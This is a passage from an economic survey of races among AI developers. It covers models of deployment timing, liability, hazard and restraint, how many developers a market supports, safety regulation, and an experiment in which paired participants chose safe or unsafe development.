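A developer that considers itself safer than its rival has an even stronger reason to deploy. If it puts its own chance of success at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70, it expects to avoid a tenth of R by going first, a gain Tan calls the "saviour premium". With R at 100, that gain covers the whole cost of deployment, so the developer would go first for a prize of any size. In this case, a larger disaster makes the race worse. Tan argues that, because of this premium, a smaller AI disaster might speed up the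 race instead of serving as a warning.

### The liability that would restore waiting

Both developers lose R in a disaster, whichever of them deploys, so this loss does not discourage either from going first. A penalty that falls only on the developer that deployed would discourage it. Tan calculates that, if the winner takes everything, the penalty for an unsafe deployment has to be 2R. This equals the two developers' combined loss in a disaster, so the one that deploys acts as if the whole loss were its own.

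In the example, a penalty of 200 raises the value at which a developer deploys from 12.5 to 62.5, where the pair's expected benefits equal its expected losses. A developer that deploys at that value still expects to lose 20, including the penalty, but it would expect to lose the same amount if it let its rival go first. The penalty thus stops deployments that would harm the pair, although a developer might still deploy at an expected loss to itself. Tan's calculation covers only the two developers. If it also counted the public's losses, the penalty would have to be larger.

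No court could collect such a penalty after a disaster that ruined everyone. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit the money before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster follows. He acknowledges that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and regards a smaller deposit as a partial deterrent. The formula also assumes that the developer pays only if its system is unsafe, so the certificate would have to distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones, which current tests do poorly for the most serious risks.

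The result also depends on k, the share of the prize that the first developer keeps. If k is 0.6 in the example, a developer will not go first until the prize is worth 62.5, the same threshold that the penalty of 200 produces. For ordinary chatbots, where k may be close to one half, the suicide region could be small or absent. Tan is instead concerned with artificial general intelligence, and assumes that the first to develop it would dominate all others.

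### When one firm's restraint lowers the risk

The model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) can produce both recklessness and restraint. Each player decides how tightly to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more useful in the contest for a prize, but loosening them beyond some unknown point causes a catastrophe for everyone. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses.

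Everyone choosing the loosest possible restrictions is always an equilibrium, because a player that tightened its own would fall behind without making anyone safer, much as in Tan's race. But the players may also settle on a stricter common level, because the first to loosen its restrictions would raise the risk for itself as well. Whether that level lasts depends only on the player that values winning most.

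Suppose two players value winning as much as they fear ruin, and their chances of winning are proportional to the strength of their technology. One of them will loosen its restrictions unless a 1 per cent loosening reduces the chance of survival by at least a sixth of 1 per cent. The more decisive a small technical lead is, the larger this reduction has to be. If even a slight lead almost guarantees victory, the only equilibrium is the most reckless one, even among players that care far more about survival than about winning.

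### Seeing a rival stop, and trusting it to stop

Players in Polborn's basic model choose once and at the same time. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms react to each other. The firms develop their technology at the same speed, and a firm that decides to stop cannot start again. The hazard (the rate at which a disaster arrives if none has happened yet) depends on the more advanced firm's technology and falls to zero once both firms have stopped.

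Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50 per cent a year and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 25 per cent. A single owner of both firms would stop when the hazard reached 25 per cent a year, because that is the net rate at which profit grows when both advance. Two competing firms that immediately see each other's decisions continue until the hazard reaches 50 per cent. Both stop at that point because each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and no longer have enough to gain from continuing alone.

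If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind while its rival continues and the danger remains. Suppose the hazard rate is 100 per cent a year, so that disaster would come after one year on average, and firms discount future profit at 10 per cent a year. If a firm takes more than 15 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. With a hazard rate just above 50 per cent, the threshold for this delay is 5 years. Firms can tolerate a longer delay when the technology is more dangerous because they have more to gain from stopping.

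When news arrives faster, the firms always stop eventually. Each still prefers to stop second, so they go somewhat too far, but the excess shrinks as detection gets faster.

Firms also need some trust in each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival may be irrational and never stop, whatever the danger. In the same example, with an average delay of two years before a firm learns of a stop, the outcome depends on the probability that each firm is rational:

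| Probability that a firm is rational | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both race until disaster |
| About 9–17% | Rational firms may stop at once or race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | Rational firms may stop at once, and racing until disaster becomes less likely as trust grows |

If each firm has a 50 per cent chance of being rational, the probability that two rational firms race until disaster is at most about 4 per cent. These requirements are low because, in the example, each firm keeps ten years' worth of profits at the current level if both stop, but little more than one year's worth if they race.

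When trust is low, detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can prolong the race. If a firm has about an 8 per cent chance of being rational, rational firms may stop at once when this news takes two and a half years on average to arrive, but not when it takes one year. With quicker news, each firm loses little by continuing until it sees that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. This is a form of the free-riding that delays deployment, but here it keeps the race going. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about seven months.

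### Low, intermediate and high hazard

A company that has stopped developing AI can usually start again. A later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. In the model, safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed. There is danger only while the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety research, so a pause does not end the danger until safety research catches up.

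Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's profit by 10 per cent a year, and that a rival doing the same lowers the firm's profit by 5 per cent. Safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and the hazard is constant whenever the technology is ahead of safety research.

If the hazard is below 2.5 per cent a year, the firms race, because racing together instead of keeping pace with safety research raises their profits by an extra 2.5 per cent a year, which more than offsets the danger. If they discount the future enough, racing also gives them the highest combined profit, so it is not a distortion by the joint-profit standard, even if it is bad for the public.

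If the hazard is between 2.5 and 5 per cent, the firms may either race or slow down. Each firm would prefer that both slow down, but a firm that slows down alone gives up its lead to a rival that keeps racing. Each may slow down if it expects the other to slow down in response, and the threat of a future race can keep both from speeding up.

Above 5 per cent, always racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm with a lead can remove the danger for a while by slowing to the pace of safety research until its rival catches up. Slowing halves its 10 per cent annual growth, but that loss is now smaller than the danger it avoids. A firm that slows down can therefore expect a rival that pulls ahead to slow down too, out of self-interest.

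Firms can still fail to hold back if the technology is already too far ahead of safety research. With the hazard and the discount rate both at 6 per cent, two equally advanced firms pause only if safety research would catch up within about ten years. If it would take longer, they race on, because they would give up too much growth and be too likely to suffer a disaster during the pause.

Secrecy also makes restraint harder to maintain when the hazard is intermediate. If a firm can develop a more advanced model in private, its rival learns of it only on release, by which time the firm has a lasting lead. The firms can sustain restraint if models stay hidden for no more than about six years when the hazard is 3 per cent, or about 14 months when it is 2.6 per cent. If profits, safety research and risks all changed ten times as fast, these limits would be a tenth as long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest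 that evaluators working inside a firm could shorten the delay by reporting its progress before release.

### Why the answers about high risk differ

Tan concludes that a larger disaster does not discourage a race, while Fudenberg and Koh find that a higher hazard can end one. Tan increases the damage, whereas Fudenberg and Koh increase the yearly chance of a disaster, but this difference is not the main reason they disagree. With a prize of 20 in Tan's example, increasing the damage also strengthens the case for waiting, provided that both developers wait.

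The main difference is what each developer expects its rival to do. In Tan's analysis, a developer assumes that its rival will deploy if it waits, so waiting cannot prevent the danger. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether the rival would in fact deploy. When the hazard is high, a rival in the lead would prefer to slow down, so the developer has little reason to assume that it would race regardless. Tan's assumption is right, however, if the rival is reckless or too confident in its own safety measures.

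The danger must also fall when firms stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, it disappears as soon as both have done so. Fudenberg and Koh note that their result reverses if the danger created so far is permanent. A firm then stops only when

g ≤ h′/(r + h),

where g is the growth rate of its profit from continuing, h is the current hazard, h′ is the rate at which further progress raises it, and r is the discount rate. Suppose that continuing raises profit by 50 per cent a year and the hazard by 10 percentage points a year, and that the discount rate is 10 per cent. A firm facing a hazard of 5 per cent stops, because 0.10/0.15 is about 0.67. At a hazard of 30 per cent it continues, because 0.10/0.40 is only 0.25. It has so little left to lose that the additional danger hardly matters.

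High risk is therefore most likely to restrain developers that can see what their rivals are doing, can still reverse course, and believe that their rivals also want to avoid the disaster. It is least likely to restrain developers near the end of a race for a single decisive prize, when one irreversible deployment decides the outcome. The same developers could move from the first situation to the second as the race progresses, which would make an early agreement easier to keep than a late one.

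### How much a race might shorten development

These models explain when firms race but not how much faster they go. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan works through a numerical scenario in which three developers compete during the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each developer chooses a constant share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future profits of all three.

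Going more slowly leaves more time for safety research, which reduces the danger at each later stage, but also means spending longer with systems that are already dangerous. A developer that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

Racing developers pass through the period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the share that maximised their combined payoff, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6 per cent. (With a quarter of computing power devoted to safety research instead of a twentieth, the figure under a common rule would be 4.1 per cent.)

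The difference comes from what a developer needs in return for one more month of delay. Under the common rule, the delay has to reduce the total hazard by only 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving the profits a month later. A racing developer requires a reduction of 8.3 points, which Li Gan divides into three parts:

- 0.25 points for the later profits, as under the common rule;
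- 0.50 points because the developer counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates, so a delay has to reduce the hazard three times as much to be worthwhile;
- 7.5 points for the lower chance of winning the prize.

The contest for the prize makes up most of this requirement, but how much of the danger it causes is less clear. The next table shows what happens when Li Gan removes each cause of the race separately.

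| Scenario | Computing power used for capability research | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No advantage from arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each developer counts all the hazard it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

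Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if developers already count all the hazard they create, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39 per cent. The two figures average 65 per cent. Neither cause alone would produce such a fast race, because a developer that ignores two-thirds of the hazard it creates gives three times as much weight to every private reason to hurry.

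The scenario assumes that the developers' computing power doubles every six months, so after 69 months it would have grown almost 2,900-fold. The share of 0.06 per cent would then be more than all the computing power they had at the start, so it would not amount to a complete halt.

One developer's restraint helps in this scenario because each developer adds its own hazard. If only one developer adopts the 0.06 per cent share, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve.

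### Why publishing every discovery would slow the developers

Li Gan finds that AI research would slow down if every developer immediately published all its discoveries about AI capabilities, even though sharing research usually speeds it up. No developer could get ahead of the others, so there would be no prize for being faster than the rest. Because they would all share the same technology, any research by one developer would bring everyone's AI closer and raise the common hazard in the same proportion. That developer would therefore weigh the full danger against the benefit of arriving sooner. Each would prefer the pace of the common rule, so nobody would need to enforce it.

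This depends on publication being complete and immediate. Developers who published late would have a head start, and those who kept some research private could still compete to get ahead. Releasing a finished model's weights is a much weaker measure, since it may reveal little about how to build the next model. Publishing only safety research is also not enough, because it does not remove the advantage of having a more capable model. Published discoveries would also reach foreign rivals, which Li Gan leaves out of the calculation.

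### Which numbers are assumptions

Li Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of developers as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same example supplies the assumption that a strict safety regime would lower the chance of catastrophe to 40 per cent. Li Gan also assumes the 50 per cent share of computing power, and sets the advantage of a head start to whatever value makes racing developers choose that share. The calculation therefore shows how strong competition would have to be for developers to finish in 18 months, and how much slower they would go under a common rule. It does not show that competition would make them finish in that time.

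The common rule is also a benchmark based only on the developers' joint profit, so it leaves out what users would lose by waiting four more years for better AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone other than the developers.

The conclusions change if the danger is smaller. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, and the contest accounts for an average of 44 per cent of the gap instead of 65 per cent. If the chance is below about 12 per cent, the contest is no longer needed to explain the race, because even without the contest, developers that counted only a third of the hazard would devote more than half of their computing power to capability research. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent for such a catastrophe. Li Gan argues that the chance in a full-speed race should be higher than these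 general estimates, but nobody has measured by how much.

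## Entry costs and the number of developers

The models of racing and waiting assume a fixed number of developers, usually two or three. In practice, the number depends on how many organisations can afford to build a leading AI model. An organisation that cannot buy enough chips never faces the choice between deploying early and waiting for a rival to go first. Economists have a standard test of whether a market has too many or too few firms, but it does not account for safety, which can change the answer.

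### What a new developer has to pay for

Korinek and Vipra divide the cost of an AI model into three parts. The largest is pre-training, in which a developer builds a general model from a huge amount of data. Adapting the model to particular tasks costs much less, as does answering each user's request. The developer pays for pre-training before it sells anything and cannot recover the money if nobody wants the model. Once trained, a model can serve many industries, so the cost per customer falls as the developer grows.

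The computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million. That figure covers only the final training run, not the trial runs before it. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training leading models had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years. At that pace, training a leading model in 2026 would cost about $1 billion to $3.5 billion. A newcomer would also need data centres. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in them.

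Even a rich newcomer may struggle to get chips. In early 2024, the chip designer Nvidia held an estimated 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Energy may also be a bottleneck for AI progress, according to Bengio and colleagues. A developer can rent chips from a cloud company instead, but the largest cloud companies also build AI models or invest in other developers. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's only cloud supplier, could use that position against OpenAI as Microsoft developed competing models.

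Data is also becoming harder to obtain. By 2024, 79 per cent of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's web crawlers, the programs that collect text for training. Google and Meta can still train on material from their own platforms. Developers can replace some human writing with AI-generated text, but this takes more computing power, which is also scarce.

Skilled researchers prefer to work where they have plenty of chips and good colleagues, so a new company has to pay them extra to leave an established one. Universities struggle to train new researchers because they lose so many of their own. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 73 per cent in 2022.

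With enough money, a company can overcome most of these obstacles quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the three highest-ranked models. Korinek and Vipra take this as evidence that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough. But few people can raise that much money, and existing developers may try to limit who gets it. In October 2024, OpenAI asked the investors in its latest funding round not to invest in its rivals.

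### How many developers the market can support

The number of leading developers depends on how far behind the best model a company can be and still count as leading. In November 2024, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic led a ranking based on users' comparisons of their models' answers. Users would have preferred the top model's answer to the fourth's only about 58 per cent of the time. Sixteen developers had overtaken the original GPT-4. A rough count for 2025 is 12, the number of companies that, according to Bengio and colleagues, published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models.

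Sales were much more concentrated than model capability. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models, together had 69 per cent of the market for generative AI, while Google had 7 per cent.

Rising training costs reduce the number of developers that a market can support, while growing demand increases it. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether costs or demand will grow faster. They compare AI with the online platforms of the early 2000s, when many companies entered and lost money for years until only one or a few survived in each market and began to earn large profits. A similar consolidation may already have started in AI in 2024, when Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the developer Inflection in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon and Google made similar deals with the start-ups Adept and Character.ai, respectively.

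### When a market has too many or too few firms

A company enters a market if it expects to make a profit, but its profit differs from its value to society for two reasons. It takes some of its sales from rivals, which economists call business stealing, so part of its profit is only their loss. Its customers also gain from lower prices or a wider choice, and the company cannot charge them for all of this gain. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) shows that whether too many or too few companies enter depends on which effect is larger.

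Suppose all AI models are alike and each costs $1 billion to train. The most any user would pay for a unit of service is $8 above its running cost, and each $1 cut in price increases sales by a billion units. Each developer chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given. With N developers, each earns 64/(N + 1)² billion dollars before training costs. The table lists profits and gains in billions of dollars.

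| Developers | Price above running cost | Profit of each developer | Consumers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 15.00 | 8.00 | 23.00 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 6.11 | 14.22 | 26.44 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 18.00 | 27.00 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.56 | 20.48 | 26.72 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 24.50 | 24.50 |

Three developers produce the largest total gain, but companies keep entering until there are seven. The fourth makes a profit of 1.56 and consumers gain 2.48 from the lower price, but the other three lose 4.32 between them, so society is 0.28 worse off. Mankiw and Whinston find that the gap widens in larger markets of this kind, with 26 firms entering where eight would be best.

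Seven developers are too many in the sense that the total gain is smaller than with three. Consumers gain 6.5 more, but the developers' combined profit falls by 9.

The result can reverse if the new model differs from the others. Suppose a developer could train a model, again at a cost of 1, for a group of specialists whom no existing model serves. The developer would earn 0.8 from them before training costs, so it does not enter. But with the same kind of demand as before, the specialists would gain 0.4 beyond what they paid, so the model would be worth 1.2 to society, more than it cost to train. In Michael Spence's 1976 model of differentiated products, free entry always leads to too few firms. Mankiw and Whinston show that this does not always hold, because business stealing can still outweigh the value of variety.

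Fierce price competition can also keep out a useful entrant. If two developers with identical models cut prices until they cover only running costs, neither can recover what it spent on training. A second developer that foresees this stays out. In the example, the single remaining developer produces a total gain of 23, whereas two selling at running cost would produce 30. Korinek and Vipra found that competition among leading developers in late 2024 was close to this extreme, with prices barely covering the cost of running the models.

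Many companies still entered, probably because investors expected large profits later. This makes it hard to tell whether AI has too many developers. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* studies 135 American cities and infers stations' costs by assuming that they enter as long as they can make a profit. The same method would underestimate the costs of AI developers that are willing to lose money for years to try to outlast their rivals.

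### How danger changes the best number

A developer may also ignore some of the harm that its model does to others. If the specialist model adds more than 0.2 to the expected harm, society is better off without it, so the entry barrier prevents a loss instead of causing one. In the larger market, the best number of developers falls from three to two if each adds more than about 0.56 in expected harm, and to one if each adds more than 3.44.

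These figures are based on the assumption that each new developer adds the same danger however many there already are. But the number of developers may also affect how careful each one is. In Polborn's model, developers loosen their restrictions to win a contest, at the risk of a catastrophe that would harm them all, and the danger is greatest when there are two of them. A single developer will win without taking risks. With more than two, a small loosening is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe would be just as bad for the developer that causes it.

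If the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen, the chance of catastrophe with N developers is

1 / [1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ)].

Here π is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how much a technical lead improves the chance of winning. The next table uses π = 0.1 and α = 3, from one of Polborn's examples. It combines the resulting risks with the total gains from the market above and assumes that a catastrophe would cost society 100 training budgets.

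| Developers | Chance of catastrophe | Total gain before counting danger | Total gain after counting danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| 2 | 6.7% | 26.4 | 19.8 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 27.0 | 20.9 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 26.1 | 21.6 |
| 7 | 3.5% | 24.5 | 21.0 |

When danger is taken into account, the total gain is highest with one developer and lowest with two. If society rejects a monopoly for other reasons, five developers are better than three. A policy that cut the number of developers from seven to three to save on training costs would slightly lower the total gain in this case.

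The result holds only if a new developer is no more eager to win than the existing ones, because the most eager developer determines how much risk all of them take. If a third developer joins two others and values winning twice as much as they do, the chance of catastrophe rises from 6.7 to 11.1 per cent. The figures also assume that the developers settle on the safest restrictions they can sustain. The developers may instead all choose the loosest restrictions possible, and avoiding that outcome is probably harder with seven developers than with two.

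### When more developers divide the same resources

In Polborn's model, caution uses none of a developer's resources. But people and chips that a company uses for safety research cannot also help it finish sooner. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies this trade-off in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. When more firms share the same resources, they shift towards speed, which brings AGI sooner and makes it more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

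A much simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose the industry has 100 units of resources, divided equally among the developers, and each developer splits its share between speed and safety. A developer's chance of reaching AGI first equals its share of all spending on speed. Each unit it spends on safety makes its AGI two percentage points more likely to be safe. A safe AGI is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, and every developer loses 1 in a disaster.

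| Developers | Each one's spending on speed | Each one's spending on safety | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff from being first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 20% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 18.2 | 64% | −0.27 |

As the number of developers rises from two to four, they increase the share of resources they spend on speed from 20 to 27 per cent. The danger rises much more, mainly because each developer has to make its own AGI safe with a smaller budget. If four developers kept the share spent on speed at 20 per cent, the chance of disaster would still be 60 per cent. In this example, sharing safety research would therefore reduce the danger more than persuading the developers to slow down. The case for having fewer developers is weaker if they can use each other's safety research.

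Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which a firm expects to lose, rather than gain, by achieving AGI, yet the firms still race. In their simple example, the critical size is three developers. With four, the winner's expected payoff is −0.27, but a developer that loses the race can expect −0.64, because it faces the same danger without any chance of the prize. Firms in Tan's "suicide region" deploy at an expected loss for the same reason, which could explain why the heads of some AI companies warn of disaster while hurrying to build the technology.

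The critical size also affects whether governments should limit computing power. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, additional resources may make AGI safer when there are few firms, because firms can then spend more on safety as well as speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect changes sign at the critical market size, so limits on computing power are more promising when there are many firms. In the simple example, halving the resources of two developers would raise the chance of disaster from 20 to 60 per cent. (The example cannot reproduce the change of sign, since extra resources always make its developers safer.)

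Dziuda therefore suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. Such consolidation improves welfare only in some conditions, and the argument for it depends on the remaining firms getting the resources of those that leave. If regulators shut down two of four developers and their chips went to other industries, each survivor would still have only 25 units. In the simple example, the chance of disaster would fall from 64 per cent to 60 per cent, rather than to 20 per cent.

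Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public developer can help in some conditions. It might reach AGI more safely than a private firm would, and it can encourage private firms to be more careful. But it is also one more competitor. Suppose a government adds a public project to the two private developers in the simple example, with 50 units of new money, 45 of which it spends on safety. The private developers then increase their spending on speed from 10 to 11, and the overall chance of disaster stays at about 20 per cent. If each private developer were promised half the usual prize whenever the public project won safely, they would slow down slightly and the chance would fall to 17 per cent. A public project is therefore more useful if private developers lose less when it wins.

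### What a market with few developers risks

Having few developers is also risky, because a flaw in one model reaches a large share of users. Suppose each developer's model has a 5 per cent chance of a serious hidden flaw. If one developer serves everyone, there is a 5 per cent chance that a flaw affects all users. If four developers share the market equally and their flaws are independent, the chance that all users are affected is only about 1 in 160,000, but the chance that at least one model is flawed rises to about 19 per cent.

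Having four developers is therefore better for a hospital that needs a working alternative when its usual model fails, but worse when a criminal needs only one unsafe model to cause great harm. On average, flaws affect 5 per cent of users in both cases. The protection against a general failure is weaker in practice because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Companies that build their products on another developer's model add even less protection, since they probably inherit its flaws.

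Fewer companies also means fewer approaches to safety. Employees who disagreed with OpenAI's increasingly commercial direction left to found Anthropic in 2021. A similar group would now probably need billions of dollars to train a competing model, so people who think their employer is careless may have little choice but to stay or leave the field. A single cautious developer might be safer than several careless ones, but if it were wrong about what makes a model safe, nobody would have a different method ready.

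Prices are also likely to be higher with fewer developers. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in less than 20 months after releasing GPT-4. Cheaper technology probably accounts for part of that fall, but OpenAI also released several updates shortly after a rival took first place in the rankings. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) notes that estimates of how much AI will raise productivity assume wide access to powerful and affordable tools, which depends largely on competition.

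The most serious objection to consolidation is that it could concentrate power. Korinek and Vipra argue that if AGI could do any mental work people can do, the market for it would be the whole economy, and a company that controlled it would also have great political influence. Developers already have some power over which businesses get ahead. For example, OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, access to GPT-4 before their competitors.

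Korinek and Vipra still accept that governments may have to give up some competition if AI becomes dangerous enough. For example, publishing a model's weights helps newcomers compete but also puts the model beyond anyone's control. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues provide a reason to give up some competition during a race to AGI. That reason is much weaker for ordinary AI products, because their failures do not ruin every developer.

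### Whether safety rules protect established companies

Safety rules can become an entry barrier. Writing a risk assessment costs about the same however many customers a company has, so it is a heavier burden for a small company. Korinek and Vipra expect the documentation that the EU's AI Act requires to be hardest on small developers. But the Act also makes developers disclose more about their models' abilities and limits, which could help newcomers compete.

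Established companies can profit from a rule that raises their costs, because it can reduce the number of competitors. In the market with seven developers, each breaks even. If a safety rule adds 0.5 to every developer's costs, the market can support only five, and each makes a profit of 0.28. The total gain falls from 24.5 to 23.6, so the rule is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 0.9 in expected harm. If the 0.5 were instead a licence fee that the government could spend on something else, the total gain would rise to 26.1 even if safety didn't improve, because less training would be duplicated.

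Some critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the dangers of AI so that governments will ban their smaller rivals. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that researchers with no stake in these companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. Alexander also notes that Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei spoke publicly about getting AI organisations to cooperate on safety.

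These replies make it unlikely that the companies invented the danger to gain an advantage. A particular rule could still harm competition, because a company that sincerely fears AI may also prefer rules that are easier for it than for its rivals. A well-intentioned rule can also keep newcomers out by accident.

Bueno de Mesquita suggests another reason companies might ask for regulation. Each company in a race may want to spend more on safety but fear falling behind, and a rule that binds all of them removes that fear. The companies would then profit because the rule made the race safer, so a rise in their profits is not enough to show that they have captured the regulator.

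Rules differ in whom they restrict. A limit on the pace of the most advanced research mainly restricts the leading developers, and Alexander describes the companies' recent proposals as attempts to coordinate a slowdown. An expensive licence for every developer, however small its model, would mainly protect the leaders. A $10 million assessment would double the budget of a company that spends $10 million on training, but add only 1 per cent to a budget of $1 billion. The EU uses the computing power used in training to decide which general-purpose models its rules cover, which can spare small developers.

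### Too few for price, variety or safety

A market can have enough developers to keep prices low but too few to provide variety, or the reverse. The first few rivals matter most for price. In the example, moving from one developer to three cuts the gap between price and running cost from 4 to 2. Halving the gap again takes four more developers, and adding them reduces developers' profits by more than users gain. If developers compete as fiercely on price as they did in 2024, even two similar models may be enough to keep prices low, provided both companies can survive.

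How much a new developer adds to variety depends more on what it offers than on how many developers already exist. A tenth general chatbot may add almost nothing, while the first model for a neglected language or profession may be very useful. Such a model often does not require a new leading developer, because a company can adapt an existing model for a fraction of the cost. But an adapted model does little to protect users from a flaw in the original. That protection requires developers who train their own models with different methods, and they face the highest entry costs.

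Economic models of a race to AGI reach different conclusions about whether having too few developers can reduce safety. Polborn's argument for more than two developers is strongest if caution requires little sacrifice and a small lead rarely decides the winner, while the argument for consolidation is strongest if safety requires large budgets that developers cannot share. The conditions favoring consolidation are more plausible for the most advanced systems because those systems are so expensive, but nobody has measured how much more companies would spend on safety if there were fewer of them. Without that measurement, making safety research easier to share is the safer choice, and it would reduce the danger in the simple example without removing any competitors.

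## What experiments and developers' conduct show

In the models of racing and waiting, firms compare their expected profits correctly. Experiments can test whether people facing a rival behave as the models predict, and companies' records may show whether real developers rush or hold back. Competition clearly hurries some kinds of work, but the evidence that it changes the timing of AI releases is much weaker.

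### A race between pairs of strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. After the fifth round and every later one, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players shared it.

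Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. In the 60 per cent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

The next table shows what a player could expect to earn by making the same choice in every round if the rival did so too.

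| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10 per cent, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. The pair also earns slightly more when both choose Unsafe than when both choose Safe, so this is not a race to the bottom by the joint-profit standard. At 60 and 90 per cent, the pair earns much more when both choose Safe, and each player earns more by matching the other's choice, as in a stag hunt.

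Players could also vary their choices from round to round. In a nine-round race at the highest risk level, 90 per cent, a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who never did would win the prize with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. That is worth about 99, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe. Players therefore had a strong incentive to edge ahead even at this level of risk.

### How the players responded

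Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and they expected attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict how often people chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe almost equally often at 60 and 90 per cent, possibly because an occasional Unsafe move was tempting in both groups.

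The experimenters added the 10 per cent group later. Its members chose Unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One figure caption reports the opposite, but the regression estimates agree that unsafe play was most common at 10 per cent.)

The main findings come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Fernández Domingos and Han chose this analysis after the original predictions had failed, which makes it more likely that the findings are due to chance. A new experiment would have to confirm them.

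Most clearly, players copied each other. After a player chose Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe in the next round were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. After a player chose Unsafe, the odds of choosing it again were about 2.8 times as high if the rival had also chosen Unsafe. This looks like the fear of missing out in the deployment game, in which a rival's early release makes early release more attractive.

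In a second analysis, which gives each pair its own underlying tendency to choose Unsafe, the estimated effect of the rival's last move is less than half as large and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The players in a pair may have influenced each other over the whole race, and that influence is hard to separate from a reaction to the latest move.

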